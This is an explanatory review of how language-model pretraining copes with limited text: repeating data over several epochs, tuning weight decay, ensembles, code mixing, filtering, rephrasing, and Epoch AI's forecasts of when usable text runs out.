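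Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how low the loss can go when text is fixed and compute is unlimited, in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They trained four sizes of model on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than the one with 600 million, even with the epoch count tuned for each. When they also tuned weight decay, the loss fell steadily with model size. The best weight decays were 8 to 32 times the usual value, and the best epoch counts were 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones. Extrapolating the loss to an infinitely large model gave 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model trained the standard way.

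Ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, did better still. The models were trained separately on the same text with different random seeds. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model. Members of large ensembles worked best with about twice as many epochs and half as much weight decay as a model used alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that overfitting may even help ensembles, since each member picks up different features of the text.

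They estimate that an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The widely quoted 5.17 figure is extrapolated from several fitted curves. The best ensemble they actually trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the standard recipe with 3.75 times as much text, and the best single model matched it with 2.09 times as much.

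If each of those five models trained for 16 epochs, as the team's tuning rule implies, training the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOPs, some 11,000 times as much as one pass over the same text with a model of the size the Chinchilla ratio recommends. Running an ensemble also takes more compute than running one of its models, but Kim and colleagues could avoid most of that extra compute by distillation, which trains a new model on text that the ensemble generates, mixed with the original corpus. A single distilled model with 300 million parameters kept 83% of the gain from an ensemble of eight.

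Another way to discourage memorisation is to change the text slightly on each repeat. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random tokens in a second copy of each passage and trained the model to predict the next token from both copies. Added to well-tuned weight decay, this had the same effect as about 1.3 times as much unique text, but each training step required two passes through the model. Chai and Xiong varied how the software splits words into tokens, which lowered the loss at eight epochs or more but raised it at four or fewer. Such methods can now be tested on NanoGPT Slowrun, a public benchmark that fixes the training text at 100 million tokens, sets no limit on compute and ranks entries by held-out loss.

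Diffusion language models extend masking by learning to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a passage instead of always predicting the next one, so each epoch gives them a different prediction task. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* that the number of epochs before the loss starts to rise grows with unique tokens as U^0.39 and shrinks with parameters as N^0.55. For a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion unique tokens, their formula predicts about 1,100 epochs, which would take about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOPs. The formula predicts when further training starts to do harm, not how long it remains worthwhile. In a single epoch, diffusion models need two to five times as much text as ordinary models for the same compute.

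Much of diffusion models' advantage on repeated data may come from comparing them with poorly tuned ordinary models. Xu and colleagues trained a 257-million-parameter model of each kind on 100 million unique tokens. At a weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. A diffusion model's reported loss is an upper bound on its true loss, so the second comparison is roughly a tie.

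### From small models to large ones

All the newer work on ordinary language models used small models or little text. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their penalty to runs on repeated text with at most 500 million parameters and 800 million unique tokens. Chai and Xiong went up to 2 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues to 1.4 billion parameters and 1.6 billion tokens, and Xu and colleagues to 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million tokens. Kim's and Xu's teams also searched for the best settings at each size, which would take a great deal of compute for a large model. The 8.7-billion-parameter runs of 2023 remain the largest of these comparisons between repeated and fresh text.

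The formulas give very different predictions when extrapolated to larger scales. Suppose that parameters and unique tokens both grow a thousandfold while the number of epochs stays the same. In Chai and Xiong's formula, the extra loss from repetition does not change, because it depends only on the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. In the four-constant formula, the extra loss grows about 30-fold with a weight decay of 0.1 but shrinks by about a third with a weight decay of 1.0. None of these studies includes a large enough run on repeated data to decide between the formulas.

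## Code, filtering and forecasts of running out of text

A developer who is short of new text can also add computer code, or keep text that the usual filters would discard. Muennighoff and colleagues tested both options on models with 4.2 billion parameters and 84 billion training tokens. They compared the models' scores on the same 19 language tasks as before, because held-out loss is a poor measure when models train on different kinds of data.

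### Code in place of prose

The team replaced part of the text with Python code, trying ten mixtures and training several models on each. Replacing up to half the tokens (42 billion) with code did not lower the average score, but beyond half the score fell quickly. Scores on two tasks improved as soon as the mixture contained any code: WebNLG, which involves describing structured data in sentences, and bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. The researchers suggest that code teaches models to keep track of changing information over long passages.

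They then combined the two results. Doubling the data with code and training on the mixture for four epochs gives eight times as many tokens, which they expected to be "just as good" as eight times as much unique data. They did not test this combination, because their experiments replaced missing text with either code or repeated text, but not both. The combination also trains on the code for four epochs, and Chai and Xiong later found that code tolerates fewer epochs than prose.

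The doubling also needs as much code as text, which is realistic for a language with little text but not for English. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 8.14 trillion tokens of filtered web pages in its data pool and only 137 billion tokens of code, selected for educational value. The developers used the code about three times, and it still made up 6.9% of the training mixture.

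### Filters and duplicates

For the filtering tests, Muennighoff and colleagues started with about 178 billion tokens. One filter kept the quarter of the text with the lowest perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia, a criterion that favours clean, conventional prose. This left 44 billion tokens, and repeating them for just under two epochs to reach 84 billion improved scores. Another filter removed documents that shared a passage of 100 characters, which left 21 billion tokens. Training on these for four epochs did not help. Filtering was more useful on OSCAR, the noisier corpus, so the team advised developers to reserve it for noisy data.

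Each filtered run also repeated its data, so the tests measured the benefit of cleaner text minus the harm from extra epochs. The main benefit Lee and colleagues found in removing duplicates was less word-for-word copying, which task scores do not measure.

Developers have since filtered more heavily, apparently with good results. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public corpora and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOPs, they attributed a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency to better corpora and a 3.7-fold gain to better model designs. The corpora also differ in size and text extraction, so filtering accounts for only part of the gain from better corpora. Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. A strict filter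 also leaves so little text that a large model would need to train on it for dozens of epochs.

### Repeating the best text more often

A developer can compromise between strict filtering and more text by repeating good documents more often than mediocre ones. The Olmo 3 team first removed duplicates, which cut the web corpus from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, and then deliberately reintroduced repetition. In a test that drew 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, training on several copies of the top 5% plus single copies of other good text worked better than training on one copy of the best quarter.

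For the final mixture, they ranked web pages by quality within each of 24 topics and gave better pages more copies, up to a maximum of seven. In one example, they discarded the worst 40% of pages and used the best 5% seven times. They also avoided repeating any whole domain more than about four to seven times. The resulting averages vary widely:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Average passes |
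|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.8 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.7 |

The developers call one pass over this mixture one epoch, although the mixture already contains repeated text. A model reported as trained for one epoch may therefore have seen some texts more than once.

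Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied uneven repetition in more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main series they mixed a small German corpus, of 50 million to 1 billion tokens, with English text that never ran out. Their formula for effective data treats the two sources differently:

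D_eff = (1 − h) · D + τ · U · (1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here h is the share of training tokens that are German, U is the number of unique German tokens, and τ is the value of a German token relative to an English one. The German part follows the 2023 formula and levels off, while the English part keeps growing. The number of passes over the German corpus that gave the lowest loss on German text rose with longer training, up to 15 to 20.

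Sedova and colleagues contrast this with the usual limit of four epochs, but the two numbers measure different things. Repeated text stays nearly as good as fresh text for roughly four epochs. Further repetition stops lowering the loss at fifteen to twenty epochs, and in the 2023 experiments with a single small corpus that point came as late as 59. The result from Sedova and colleagues also concerns only German, whereas Hernandez and colleagues, who found that a heavily repeated subset did great damage, measured the loss on data outside that subset.

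Repeating a very small selection of excellent text still works badly. Sedova's team compared the top 1% of a web corpus, 26 million tokens, with broader selections. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the top 10%. If a tenth of those training tokens came from the top 1%, the model would see each document about 115 times, far more than Olmo 3's maximum of seven.

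### Rephrasing instead of repeating

Another option is to have a language model rewrite the text, so that each pass presents the same facts in different words. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI did this for a trillion-parameter model. The company split long documents into chunks to avoid losing content, prompted a language model to rewrite passages in various styles and from various perspectives, and checked that each version kept its source's meaning.

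They compared three ways of training an early version of Kimi K2 on encyclopedia text, using SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 each | 28.94% |

Most of the gain came from the first rewrite, even though the model trained on that rewrite ten times. Variety can explain only the last 1.55 points. The rest may come from clearer wording or from knowledge that the rewriting model contributed. The comparison has no run on fresh text, so it doesn't measure how useful a rephrased token is relative to a new one. In practice, Moonshot rephrased each corpus at most twice, and its researchers list factual errors and scaling to large datasets as open problems.

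### How Epoch AI forecasts the date

The best-known forecasts of when developers will run out of text come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. These forecasts compare the projected size of the largest training sets with an estimate of all usable text. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality English text around 2024. It estimated the stock of such text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that about half was web pages and half was curated sources such as books and scientific papers.

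The later forecast is in the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). The researchers estimated the number of pages in Google's index from the number of search results for 100 words of known frequency. This gave about 250 billion pages, which they converted to tokens using about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they estimated a total of around 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, and multiplied that portion by 3 to 5 to allow for repetition.

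Villalobos and colleagues base their repetition factor on Muennighoff and colleagues, whom they cite for a maximum gain of 3 to 15 times. This range probably refers to the decay constants of 2.9 and 15.4 in two versions of the formula. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper end to 5 because a gain of 15 would take far more epochs than developers normally use. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives the factor as 2 to 5. Under the published formula, gains of 3 and 5 take about 3 and 5.5 epochs respectively, so the forecast does not depend on the disputed values for 16 or 40 epochs.

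A usable share of 20% and a repetition factor of 4 give about 400 trillion effective tokens. Epoch AI's headline estimate is 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The forecast assumes that the stock grows by at most 10% a year, whereas training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year and the largest held around 10 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues averaged the trend in training set size with a projection based on compute, in which data grows with the square root of compute at 20 tokens per parameter. The median date for a training run that uses the whole stock is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032, and that run would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOPs.

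At 2.4-fold annual growth, the repetition factor of 3 to 5 delays the date by only 1.3 to 1.8 years. Epoch AI also raised its estimate of high-quality text about fivefold, after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can outperform curated sources. This adds another 1.8 years, and the two changes together account for most of the shift from 2024 to 2028.

The forecast also depends on how developers use their compute. Many train smaller models on more text, exceeding the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. If they use five times that ratio, the median date moves to 2027. At 100 times, it would have been 2025.

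### How much time repetition buys

The delay can also be calculated directly. Suppose one training run uses all the available text once, with a model of the size the Chinchilla law recommends. As compute grows, developers increase model size and the number of epochs in equal proportion. A run with four epochs then has four times the parameters and four times the training tokens, so it takes 16 times the compute. If compute for the largest runs grows fourfold a year, developers reach four epochs after two years and sixteen epochs, which take 256 times the compute, after four years.

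Later epochs are worth less, so these runs achieve less than their compute suggests. The complete 2023 formula gives the amount of compute that would reach the same loss with unlimited fresh text. The lower values below use the published discount for excess parameters, and the higher values assume that excess parameters keep their full value, as the later refits suggest:

| Epochs | Compute used | Years of growth | Equivalent compute with fresh text | Equivalent years |
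|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 times | 2 | 12 to 15 times | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| 16 | 256 times | 4 | 62 to 167 times | 3.0 to 3.7 |

The result depends heavily on the growth rate and on how developers divide the compute between a larger model and more epochs. Villalobos and colleagues' 2.4-fold annual growth in data implies almost sixfold annual growth in compute, which shortens the delays to 1.6 and 3.2 years. If developers keep the model the same size and add only epochs, four epochs take four times the compute of one, or one year of growth at fourfold a year. Epoch AI's date of 2028 already allows for repetition, so adding any of these delays to it would count repetition twice.

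The least certain assumption is that the 2023 formula holds for models hundreds of times larger than any in the experiments. The simple penalty that Lovelace and colleagues proposed, P · R · N/U, predicts a very different result. For the four-epoch run it adds about 0.014 to the loss, close to the increase of about 0.011 that Muennighoff and colleagues measured at 8.7 billion parameters. But this penalty does not shrink as models and corpora grow together, while the benefit of scaling does. With 100 trillion unique tokens, the Chinchilla law predicts that quadrupling both model and data would lower the loss by only about 0.013, so the penalty would cancel the whole gain. Strong weight decay might cut the penalty by about 70%, but nobody has tested either formula near this scale.

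### Relief or ceiling

Epoch AI treats the four-epoch result as easing the shortage of text, since it helped to delay the forecast date for running out by several years. Muennighoff and colleagues likewise present repetition as a way to keep scaling beyond the expected limits. Their formula also implies a ceiling, because the value of repeated text levels off however much compute a developer has.

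Some researchers emphasise the limited supply of data, though they don't rely on epoch counts. When it announced Kimi K2, Kimi cited OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's view that human data is a finite "fossil fuel", and added that it is growing far more slowly than compute. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, has warned of a "data wall" by the end of the decade. Others have put fairly low odds on a serious slowdown. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 10% chance that a shortage of data would halt scaling, and in 2022 Epoch AI's staff gave about a 20% chance of a significant slowdown by 2040.

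AI could keep progressing even if the supply of text limits pretraining. With a fixed dataset, larger models would still improve for a while, and Epoch AI estimates that the gain could equal up to a further hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training. Developers can also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for success. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) presents this as a new direction for scaling because the supply of text limits pretraining. Patel and Han think that pretraining will stall if synthetic text is of little use, but they see no particular reason to expect that, and they do not regard pretraining as the most important question for AI progress overall.

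### Dataset sizes in recent models

On the trend in Epoch AI's forecast, the largest training sets would have about 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Two open models with detailed reports used fewer. Olmo 3's main mixture had 5.9 trillion tokens, and Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion. According to the model card for *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot then continued training on about 15 trillion more, but these include images and may overlap with the earlier text.

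OpenAI and Google did not disclose the dataset sizes of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred them from estimates of compute. Patel and Han say that leading models now use up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens per parameter. By Epoch AI's projections, training at that ratio would already have used up the whole stock of text, including repeats, but no published dataset confirms this.

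The best sources run short well before the web as a whole does. Kimi K2's training set is only about 15% of the roughly 100 trillion unique, usable tokens implied by Epoch AI's estimate, yet its developers rephrased encyclopedia text, and Olmo 3's developers made more than four passes over mathematical web pages.

The same is true of some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, compared with about 49% for English, according to figures Stan cites from the tracking firm W3Techs. Large Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Douyin do not share their data with outside developers. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, energy and healthcare.
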